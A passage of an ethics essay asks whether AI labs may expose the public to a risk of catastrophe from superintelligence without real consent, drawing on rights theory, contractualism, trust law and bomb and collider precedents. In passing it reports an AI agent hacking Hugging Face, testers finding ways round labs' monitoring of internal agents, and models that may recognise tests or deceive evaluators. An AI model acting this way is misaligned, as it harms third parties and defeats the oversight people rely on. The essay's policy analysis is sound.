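McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, relies on rights rather than hypothetical consent. He argues that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, however small. He thinks a large enough benefit can override this right, so it doesn't give everyone a veto. If you are away on holiday and your neighbour suddenly needs some of your medicine to stay alive, she may take it, but she then has to compensate you. In the same way, a woman's need to drive to work can override pedestrians' right against the tiny risk she imposes on them. Greater risks need greater benefits, and some risks are so great that in normal circumstances no benefit is enough.

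McCarthy also thinks that people should usually ask before overriding a right, unless asking would be too burdensome. Asking is often hard because they don't know who will bear the risk, or because they are imposing a very small risk on a great many people. Neither reason applies to a lab, and asking is hardly too burdensome if the alternative is to impose a 10% risk of death.

McCarthy compares two rules for deciding what compensation people are due. Under the Direct Payment Rule, someone who imposes a risk pays everyone who bears it, whether or not it harms them. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, she pays only the people she harms, but compensates them in full. McCarthy argues that a guarantee of full compensation is as good as a payment in advance, because the person ends up no worse off whatever happens. The Natural Lottery Rule is also much easier to administer. For a one-in-ten-thousand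 risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires ten thousand times as many payments in the long run, and somebody has to work out the probability. McCarthy therefore thinks the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks.

The Natural Lottery Rule can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or to collect, so the lab would have to pay in advance. Jones's figure is $100,000 for a 1% chance of death. If we scale that in proportion to the risk, a one-in-a-million risk would cost the lab $10 a person, or $80 billion worldwide, which the largest technology companies could afford. A 10% risk would cost $1 million a person, or $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times what the world produces in a year. Jones's estimate is for Americans, and using average incomes worldwide would lower the cost of a 10% risk, but it would still be far more than any lab could pay.

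A lab might answer that it will compensate people with centuries of healthy life. That could count on McCarthy's account, since compensation only has to make someone's prospects as good as they would have been without the risk. But it has to do this for each person. The chance of a cure more than makes up for a 20% risk for the dying man, but not for the healthy girl, who should accept a risk of only about 10% on the figures above. It also doesn't make up for the risk to the farmer in Peru, if she is right that she has a one-in-ten chance of ever receiving the new medicine.

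### A justification for each person

Scanlon's contractualism may be more helpful to a lab. Contractualists want to justify an act to each person it affects, so they don't let small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. If we can either save one woman's life or spare a million people a headache, they think we must save the woman.

It is less clear what contractualists should say about risk. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposed judging complaints ex ante, by the chances each person faces before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the idea with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a permanently paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so we can expect about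 a thousand children to die.

Frick nevertheless chooses the second vaccine. Suppose we were choosing for only one child, Ann, and scored life in full health as 10 and life with a paralysed leg as 8. The first vaccine would give Ann 8 and the second 9.99 on average, so we should choose the second for her. The same reasoning applies to every other child. If a child dies, we can say that we did what was best for that child, given what we knew.

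If a lab could say this to everyone, it wouldn't have to claim that anyone had consented, and nobody would have a veto. But Frick's example works neatly because all the children face the same odds, while the dying man and the healthy girl face different ones.

When people's prospects differ, Frick minimises the strongest individual complaint, which favours the lab. If the lab waits five years, the dying man loses an 80% chance of a long life. If it launches now, the girl runs an extra 8% risk of death. His complaint is much stronger than hers, even though billions of people are in her position, because contractualists don't add complaints together. Even if five years of research would make superintelligence perfectly safe, the interests of one dying man could justify launching at any risk below about 50%.

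Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and contractualists have ways to avoid it. They could give more weight to complaints about being killed than to complaints about not being saved, or they could let complaints add up if each is serious enough compared with the strongest one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives a test of seriousness based on Alex Voorhoeve's work. A complaint about a smaller burden counts against a greater one only if a person would be allowed to refuse the smaller burden when accepting it would save someone else from the greater one. For example, it would be wrong to refuse to cross a slightly dangerous road to help a choking child, so complaints about tiny risks don't count against a likely death.

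An extra 8% risk of death would pass Curran's test, because few people would blame a passer-by who refused to run such a risk for a stranger. The complaints of the girl and the billions like her would then count together. Waiting would be easier to justify, because about 310 million people would die during the five-year wait, while an extra 8% risk for eight billion people comes to more than 600 million deaths on average.

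Rüger makes a different objection, that the answer Frick's theory gives can depend on what we happen not to know. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, whose occupants would survive with disfiguring injuries, and we have to choose which. If we can see who is in each box, contractualists agree that we should save the person in the ordinary one. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage then has only a 1-in-26 chance of dying if the villain shoots at the ordinary box. If a life with those injuries scores 9.5 out of 10, each hostage has slightly better prospects if we let someone die, and Frick's theory implies that we should. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent.

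A lab could benefit from the same kind of ignorance, perhaps without meaning to. While nobody knows which people will get the new medicine, the lab can tell everyone that they have a good chance of getting it. If the lab learned who would not get it, those people would have a much stronger complaint.

### Two risks with the same average

One technology might expose each of eight billion people to a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, as a slightly unsafe appliance in every home would. Another might have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once.

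| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | One in a million | One in a million |
| Average number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| What would happen | Almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300 people would die | Almost certainly nobody would die, but otherwise everyone would |
| People left if it goes badly | Almost everyone | Nobody |

Many people feel that the shared risk is worse, but it is hard to find a theory that explains why. The two risks are equal if we count only expected deaths among people alive today, and also on Frick's theory, since each person has the same chance of dying under both. McCarthy's rule about benefits doesn't distinguish them either.

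But McCarthy's theory does distinguish the appliance risk from the extinction risk when it comes to compensation. The appliance company could pay the families of the 8,000 dead. At Jones's valuation this would cost about $80 billion, the same total as paying everyone $10 in advance. After an extinction, compensation would be impossible. Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge complaints ex ante can't explain even the payments to the families. Before anyone died, each person's complaint was only a millionth as strong as a complaint about certain death, so it can justify only a tiny fraction of full compensation.

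Other contractualists judge complaints ex post, by the outcomes they expect. This does separate the two risks, but it makes the appliances harder to justify than the shared risk, which is the wrong way round. We can be sure that the appliances will kill somebody, and that person's complaint will be stronger than anyone's complaint about doing without them. Endörfer explains that this view makes even air travel hard to justify. We expect the shared risk to kill nobody, so each person has almost no complaint about it.

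Curran reaches a similar result when she asks whom a donor should help. The donor can save ten patients or pay for AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of everyone in a country of 100 million people dying. The research saves 50 lives on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody, with a tiny chance of saving all 100 million. Curran concludes that someone who is sceptical about adding up complaints should save the ten patients. Her case is about helping people rather than endangering them, but the same reasoning would make a small risk of extinction easier to justify than a few thousand scattered deaths.

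In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James describes the underlying problem. Contractualists who look at actual outcomes find it hard to justify most public policy. If they look only at the chances in advance, it is unclear how their view differs from adding up costs and benefits.

We could explain why the shared risk is worse by counting the loss of civilisation and of everyone who would have lived later. But Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that contractualists can't count these losses. In her view, they can object to the suffering and deaths of people who exist and to the psychological trauma of extinction, but not to the fact that millions of other people would never be born. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge her and Frick on whether people who may never exist can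 have claims on us.

Whoever wins this argument, a simpler difference is whether anyone can correct the mistake. After 8,000 scattered deaths, the survivors can find out what went wrong and take the appliance off the market. Altman's "iterative deployment" assumes that people can correct mistakes in this way. That assumption fails for extinction because nobody would be left to make the correction.

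The puzzle also matters less as the risk grows. If each person's risk of death is one in a million, each has only a weak complaint, so we have to explain why eight billion weak complaints about a shared risk should stop a project. At the 10% risk that Hubinger fears, each person has a serious complaint about her own chance of dying, whether or not anyone else dies with her.

### When the majority says yes

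If 60% of a town votes to build a dam, the other 40% haven't consented to it. They may still have to accept the result, partly because they had an equal say and can try to win the next vote.

Neither reason applies fully to a national vote on superintelligence. If the launch killed everyone, there would be no next vote. Most of the people at risk would also have had no say. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even if they all voted yes, the other 96% would not have consented.

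A world vote would solve that problem but still leave out children. About three in ten people alive are under 18, and healthy children have the most to gain from waiting. Parents usually decide for their children, but only within limits. American rules for medical research let parents enter a child in a trial that carries more than a minor risk and might help her directly, but only if the balance of risk and benefit is at least as good for her as that of the available alternatives. The healthy girl has a better alternative, which is to wait five years, so by that standard her parents couldn't accept the gamble for her, even if they wanted it for themselves, though the parents of a child dying of leukaemia might be able to.

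### People who are not born yet

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, asks whether future people could consent to genetic changes we make now that they will inherit. He argues that the idea is confused, because people who don't exist can neither consent nor refuse. Their later approval wouldn't help, because permission has to come before the act. If a man steals a bicycle and its owner later lets him keep it, she has forgiven the theft, but he still took the bicycle without permission.

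Gunderson thinks we can't presume the consent of future people either. We can guess what an unconscious woman would want because she already has values to go by. But we don't know what people will value several generations from now, and some might turn down even greater intelligence. He suggests that we can at most do what we believe is in their best interests, in which case their consent plays no part.

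If Gunderson is right, a lab can't count future generations among the people who would agree to the gamble, however much they might gain from a cure for ageing. But a critic of the lab can't say that future generations refuse, either. Gunderson agrees with the bioethicist Søren Holm that it would be absurd to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, on the grounds that she hadn't consented to its prevention.

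Gunderson proposes that we instead protect what he calls moral autonomy, the ability to think about right and wrong and act on one's conclusions. We should act so that future people will have this ability, whatever they turn out to want. This principle gives us little reason to avoid extinction, since there would be no future people. But it would matter if humanity survived and permanently lost control to AI, because people might then be born for centuries into a world where they could decide very little for themselves. Even if everyone alive today agreed to run that risk, they couldn't agree to it for the people born into that world.

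## May a lab judge for itself what the public would accept?

Even if people's likely agreement could justify the gamble, and a majority were enough, somebody would still have to decide whether people would agree, and to how much danger. Step 5 of the public-consent argument allows the lab to decide this itself. The lab would judge both how likely a catastrophe is and the highest chance the public would accept, although it makes money if its answers permit the gamble.

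### A trustee with something to gain

Suppose a woman manages a trust for her grandchildren. The trust owns a cottage she would love to live in, so she buys it for 5% more than an estate agent's valuation. In most American states the grandchildren can ask a court to cancel the sale, even though she paid a good price. Lawyers call this the no-further-inquiry rule, because a judge who learns that the trustee was on both sides of a deal doesn't go on to ask whether the deal was fair.

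The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, lets such a sale stand if the person who set up the trust allowed it, if a court approved it, or if the beneficiaries consented. Their consent doesn't count if they didn't know their rights or the important facts. The grandmother can't rely on her own belief that the children would have been happy to sell.

The rule applies to honest people too. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor who advised a family trust thought a company the trust part-owned was badly run. He and a member of the family bought control with their own money and improved the business, making large profits for themselves and the trust. The House of Lords made them give up their own profits, apart from payment for their work, because they had used their position without everyone's informed consent.

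Some lawyers think this is too harsh. John Langbein, a trust scholar at Yale, argued in 2005 that trustees should be able to defend a deal by proving that it was in the beneficiaries' best interest. American company law is already looser. A director's deal with her own company can stand if informed colleagues with no stake in it approve, or if a court finds it fair. A lab could reasonably ask for the looser standard, but even under that standard someone other than the person with the stake makes the judgement.

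These rules don't bind the labs directly, and Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty to something as broad as "humanity" could constrain OpenAI at all. But the reason for the rules still applies to labs, because their owners have a great deal at stake. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI's business, and current and former employees and other investors hold about 47%. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Altman said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. An employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of the company would have held about $17.5 million in shares.

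A defender can rightly point out that the lab's staff would die too if the gamble went wrong, while a trustee who buys a cottage cheaply faces no such risk. On Jones's figures, someone for whom extra money quickly loses its value shouldn't accept a 10% chance of death even for unlimited wealth, so few sane millionaires would knowingly make that trade. Money is more likely to affect their beliefs about the danger than to make them accept it.

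Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists outside the companies would weigh speed against safety very differently, because they stand to lose as much from a catastrophe but gain much less from going faster. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years, thinks money isn't the only problem. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong.

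Anthropic seems to accept the general point. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that the people who evaluate Anthropic's models hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. These conditions would exclude its founders and many of its staff.

### How reliable are a lab's own estimates?

The conflict of interest would matter less if labs were good at estimating the danger. The most useful evidence comes from Anthropic, which published its reasoning in August 2026 in its second *Risk Report* (2026), covering models up to July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests,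 had a gap that nobody there noticed for eleven months.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models couldn't yet do that much, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

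An inspector might likewise agree that a lion cub is safe to keep in a flat because it is still small. He could be right, but his reason would stop applying as the cub grew. The public-consent argument is about superintelligence, so a lab that relied on its own estimate would need evidence that a very capable model was safe.

Such evidence is hard to get. Häggström points out that we learn little from testing a model that is able and inclined to deceive its testers, so a lab has to assume part of what the test is supposed to show. Anthropic admits a version of this problem in the limitations of its assessment, where it says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

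METR also checked Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which matters because AI that builds better AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

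*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public about the speed-up from AI with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. Privately, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Nobody lied, but because the estimate was so close to two, a small change of emphasis could make it sound more or less alarming, and Anthropic chose the emphasis.

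Outsiders can't easily check a lab's choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it.

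### Assessors who can look but not stop

The labs have started to give outsiders access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises, one with Anthropic in March 2026 and one with OpenAI in October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks looking for ways round the systems the companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

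On October 15 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish, though it could have vetoed the October review. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. It too can redact confidential information, and it can ask for delays.

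Amodei has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight. But the comparison with banking fails in one important way, because a bank supervisor reports to an agency that can fine the bank or close it, while METR can only write a report.

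Cotra, who helped write METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that this would remain a problem even with stronger powers. A "low" risk could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, which would call for very different decisions.

Better assessors could improve a lab's estimate of the danger, but they couldn't tell it how much danger the public would accept. Similarly, being able to tell the grandchildren whether the cottage has dry rot doesn't entitle a surveyor to agree to sell it for them.

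### One mistaken lab is enough

Several labs are trying to build superintelligence, and any one of them could take the risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the danger of such situations in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

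Suppose the AI gamble is unacceptable, and each of five labs has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the public would accept it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one lab goes ahead. With ten labs, that chance would be 65%.

The labs' judgements are unlikely to be independent, because their staff read the same research, move between the same companies and face the same competition. If the labs tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, there are fewer separate chances for one of them to go wrong.

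| How the five labs' mistakes are related | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead | Chance that all five are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half the time they all judge alike, otherwise independently | 25% | 5% |
| They always judge alike | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between the labs' judgments makes a wrong launch less likely, but it also makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If five labs independently concluded that the public would accept the gamble, that would be strong evidence, but if they always judge alike, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one lab's judgment. The pressures they share may also make each lab more likely to be wrong. If competition raised each lab's chance of error from 10% to 30%, the chance of a wrong launch would be 30% even if they always judged alike.

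Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this position should be more willing to conform to the group, for instance by pooling their evidence or taking a vote. Even a lab that can't consult the others should remember that its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if the others have held back. For example, one of five labs might start out thinking the gamble is as likely to be acceptable as not, and know that each lab independently gets such questions right nine times in ten. If it says yes and the other four say no, its yes cancels out one no, and the remaining three make the odds 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, against the gamble being acceptable.

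A defender can say that no lab is in this position, since the leading labs are all going ahead. But people who think the gamble is unacceptable rarely start a company to take it, and some who later come to think so, like Coxon and Saunders, leave. So the people still making the decisions are a poor sample of informed opinion, even if each of them is careful.

### The same risk at every release

A lab also makes this judgement more than once. As Häggström warned, a 2% risk at every release soon adds up. After *n* releases the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, a lab would have to keep the risk of each below about 0.06%.

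*AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google announced one version of Gemini 4 only two weeks after another. Even if five labs each released a new model only every two months, they would reach 35 releases in 14 months.

The formula assumes that the risk of each release is independent of the others, which may be wrong. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce trustworthy models, then surviving one release is good evidence that the next similar one is safe. In the extreme case, the total risk stays at 2% however many models the labs release. But a much more capable model may fail in ways its predecessors couldn't, so some of the risk will be new each time. A lab that judges only its own next release has no reason to count the risks its competitors have already taken, though the farmer in Peru bears all of them.

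### Better us than them

Labs can also argue that the public is on their side because somebody is going to build superintelligence, and the public would rather a careful lab did it than a careless one. Saunders defines racing in similar terms, as a company doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks the world is better off if it wins.

Suppose a guest at a party in the mountains needs a ride home. Two men offer to drive her, one who has had two beers and one who has had six. She goes with the man who has had two, but she agrees only because he is the less dangerous choice, and she would have preferred a sober driver. If he had hidden a sober guest's car keys, he couldn't defend himself by saying that she chose him.

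A person who would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a careful lab to avoid a 20% risk from a careless one may not accept that 10% if waiting could reduce it to 2%. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superhuman AI to be built only once it was safe, or never, which suggests that they would prefer to wait.

How far a lab may rely on the race argument therefore depends on whether it helped to create the race. In 2015 Altman emailed Musk to suggest that Google shouldn't be the company to develop powerful AI, and they helped to found OpenAI. People who left OpenAI because they wanted to be more careful founded Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Each founder may have been sincere, and some may have been right about their rivals. But each time, founders who thought a better company should win the race added another company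 to it.

The law often limits how far people can plead an emergency they helped to create. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft criminal code, lets people break the law to avoid a greater evil, but someone who recklessly brought about the situation can't use that defence against a charge of recklessness. By analogy, a lab that did nothing to speed up the AI race would have a stronger case for pleading an emergency than one that spends hundreds of billions of dollars trying to lead it.

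Amodei has given the best reply to this. In October 2026 he answered Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show the risks were under control. In the reply, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He has found this "hugely more effective" when that company is at the frontier. He cites Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law and its costly filters against biological weapons, and says dropping the promise was necessary for flexibility.

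If he is right, Anthropic's withdrawal could make things worse. Its customers, engineers and computing power would go to rivals, and it would lose its influence over those companies. A lab whose presence cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 19% would save an expected 80 million lives, which is a strong reason to stay.

The effect on rivals wouldn't have to be large, either. Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly taking the gamble, so there is a 34% chance that at least one does. Adding a fifth lab with a 5% chance of error raises the total to 38%. But if its example lowers each of the other labs' chance of error below about 8.8%, the world is safer with the fifth lab than without it. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did, which is some evidence that examples spread. Weaker standards can spread in the same way, though, and Anthropic has dropped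 a promise that its rivals might have copied.

Labs can be jointly responsible for a danger even if the more modest reply is true and one lab's withdrawal would change nothing. If five gunmen fire at the same man, each can truthfully say that the man would have died without his shot. Similarly, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with five labs racing, still 20% with four, and 2% if all five wait. Each lab could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would not reduce the risk, but together the labs would be responsible for most of it.

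Even the stronger reply justifies staying near the frontier more easily than it justifies going as fast as possible. OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it would slow its model development after one of its agents hacked Hugging Face. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. Both companies kept competing. A lab can't easily claim that competition leaves it no choice when it has already found some room to slow down.

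Saunders also suggests that before a lab relies on the race, it should make a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation, even if it expects them to fail. It should write down the conditions under which it would stop racing, and keep checking whether its rivals are as close as it thinks, since a competitor that stays close by copying the leader may not be able to overtake it. Saunders mentions Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first and resigned once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't.

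An English court rejected a version of the argument that "somebody else will take it anyway" in *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. Lord King made the trustee hand it over, even though the child seemed to have lost nothing. He admitted that this left the trustee "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but he worried that few trustees would get leases renewed for children if they could profit when renewals fell through. A lab that profits from the AI race until there is an agreement to limit it has the same reason not to try very hard for one.

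## What would real public authorization look like?

Some of the people who run the labs have publicly doubted that the decision should be theirs. In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new board that would govern AI. He added that if he weren't involved, he would be asking why these people "get to decide what happens to me". The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, a 2023 essay by Louise Liebeskind, quotes both remarks alongside an ABC interview in which Altman said that "society" should put limits on ChatGPT. The interviewer asked whether he would press a button to stop AI if it had a 5% chance of ending the world, and he said he would press one to slow it down. A decade after the New Yorker interview, the public does not elect any of OpenAI's directors.

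Amodei was just as frank when Anderson Cooper asked him on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he answered (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was uneasy about a few companies making such decisions and wanted more regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so the companies were largely policing themselves. In an interview a few months later, Amodei said the power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

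A defender can reply that nobody elected Thomas Edison either. But Edison didn't think the light bulb might kill everyone.

### Bombs and colliders

Some Manhattan Project physicists faced a similar decision. They feared that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. According to the British astronomer Martin Rees, in *Existential Risks*, Hans Bethe and two colleagues found a large margin of safety before the first test. The reason, according to a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is that hot air loses energy as radiation faster than the fusion reactions can supply it, so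 the fire would go out.

Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the calculations that could have produced such a number. Bethe suggested, through a colleague, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton was describing a limit set on everyone's behalf, which the public first heard about in 1959. Saunders adds that the project's leaders kept most of Congress in the dark about the bomb itself. They had a good reason, since Germany might have learned of the bomb, but Saunders thinks that if anyone seriously doubted Congress would approve, somebody should have told Congress.

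The next scare came in 1999, before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York switched on a new particle collider. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched and eventually consume the Earth. A panel of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this couldn't happen. As a further check, they noted that the Moon had survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, and they calculated the highest chance of disaster consistent with that evidence. On their more pessimistic assumptions this was about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error".

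Kent pointed out that no sane person would find a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comforting. The figure was an upper limit, and the true risk may well have been zero, but the panel had presented the limit as reassuring in itself. After he complained, the panel withdrew the remark and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorized the experiment based partly on the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for authorization again, and in 2003 its website still linked to the uncorrected report.

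Kent made a mistake of his own, giving the panel's figure as one in 5,000. The error stood in print until a legal scholar, Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, questioned it after copying it into an article. People with no stake in an experiment can get the numbers wrong too, so it helps to have several of them check.

To find a better limit, Kent started from British rules for burying nuclear waste. Operators must keep reducing the danger until the people most exposed face a risk below one in a million a year, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Suppose an accident would kill five. The rule then tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year on average. For a catastrophe that would kill six billion people to cause no more deaths than that on average, its probability has to be below

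5 × 10⁻⁶ / 6 × 10⁹, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

That is one in a million billion, and Kent would go lower still to allow for future generations.

The table compares the limits that various people have suggested with the 10% risk that Hubinger fears from AI. The figures cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable chance of global catastrophe | How many times larger 10% is |
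|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI | 2% | 5 |
| Saunders, for the first bomb test | Below one in 1,000 | More than 100 |
| Compton, for the first bomb test | Three in a million | 33,000 |
| Comparison with asteroids, reported by Rees | One in 10 million | 1 million |
| Rees, on what the public might demand of a collider | One in a billion, or even a trillion | 100 million or more |
| Kent, from nuclear waste rules | One in a million billion each year | 100 trillion |

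A lab can fairly object that AI could lead to cures for diseases, while colliders offer knowledge about particles. Rees himself cites Freeman Dyson's warning about "the hidden cost of saying no", and Kent accepts that large benefits could justify a non-negligible risk. The public might well tolerate more danger for a cancer cure than for a better theory of matter.

But consent depends mainly on who chose the numbers. Kent complained that scientists picked by the people running the experiments were deciding, case by case, how much risk everyone else should bear. He wanted acceptable limits agreed well in advance, in debates that included experts with no stake in the experiment. He also thought policy should rest on the majority's view. Rees likewise leaves it to the public to demand assurance before "sanctioning such an experiment".

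Neither happened with the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine that CERN, the European physics laboratory, started up in 2008. Physicists reviewed its safety in 2003 and 2008 and found no danger worth worrying about either time. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, sued in the United States to stop it, but an appeals court threw the case out, saying that "speculative fear of future harm does not constitute an injury" (Powell (2018), in *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe*). ETC Group, a campaign organization, wondered in *The black hole of unknowing* what would happen in a referendum, and suspected that the public would at least ask some questions.

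The physicists were almost certainly right about the collider, and billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions supported their view. There is no comparable natural experiment for superintelligence. A court that followed the same reasoning would also turn away the farmer in Peru until the harm had happened, however large the risk.

### What counts as permission

Suppose a woman agrees to an operation on her left knee. Her signature gives the surgeon permission because it is her knee, and her brother could not have signed for her. The surgeon has told her the risks, and she was free to refuse. She has agreed only to the knee operation, so he may not operate on anything else while she is asleep. She can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes hold.

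An act that authorized a lab to risk a catastrophe would need the same features.

- **The right people.** The decision has to come from the people who would bear the risk, or from a body they have empowered to make it for them.
- **Adequate information.** They need to know what could go wrong, how likely it is, what they stand to gain and what else they could choose.
- **Power to refuse.** If they say no, the lab has to stop.
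- **A defined scope.** The permission has to say which systems it covers and how much risk it allows.
- **A way to withdraw.** They must be able to take the permission back while that would still make a difference.

Saunders suggests that the information take the form of a written case from the lab, which would include the harm to people outside the company and examine the benefits as rigorously as the risks. Independent reviewers would then check it. He would want the benefits to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, in case the calculations are wrong. He also ranks the evidence a lab might offer. The strongest is mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI. Extensive tests that fail to find a danger fall somewhere in the middle. The weakest is "vibes", when people who have used a system a little think it is probably fine.

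The ability to withdraw permission is the hardest feature to secure, because nobody can take back permission for a superintelligence that has escaped human control. Medicine has a partial answer for operations that are hard to reverse, such as sterilisation. Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, ordinarily pays for one only if the patient signed the consent form at least 30 days before. A public could similarly give permission in stages, with each stage lapsing unless people renewed it. The last decision would have to come before anyone built a system that people might be unable to switch off.

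### Laws, accords and pledges

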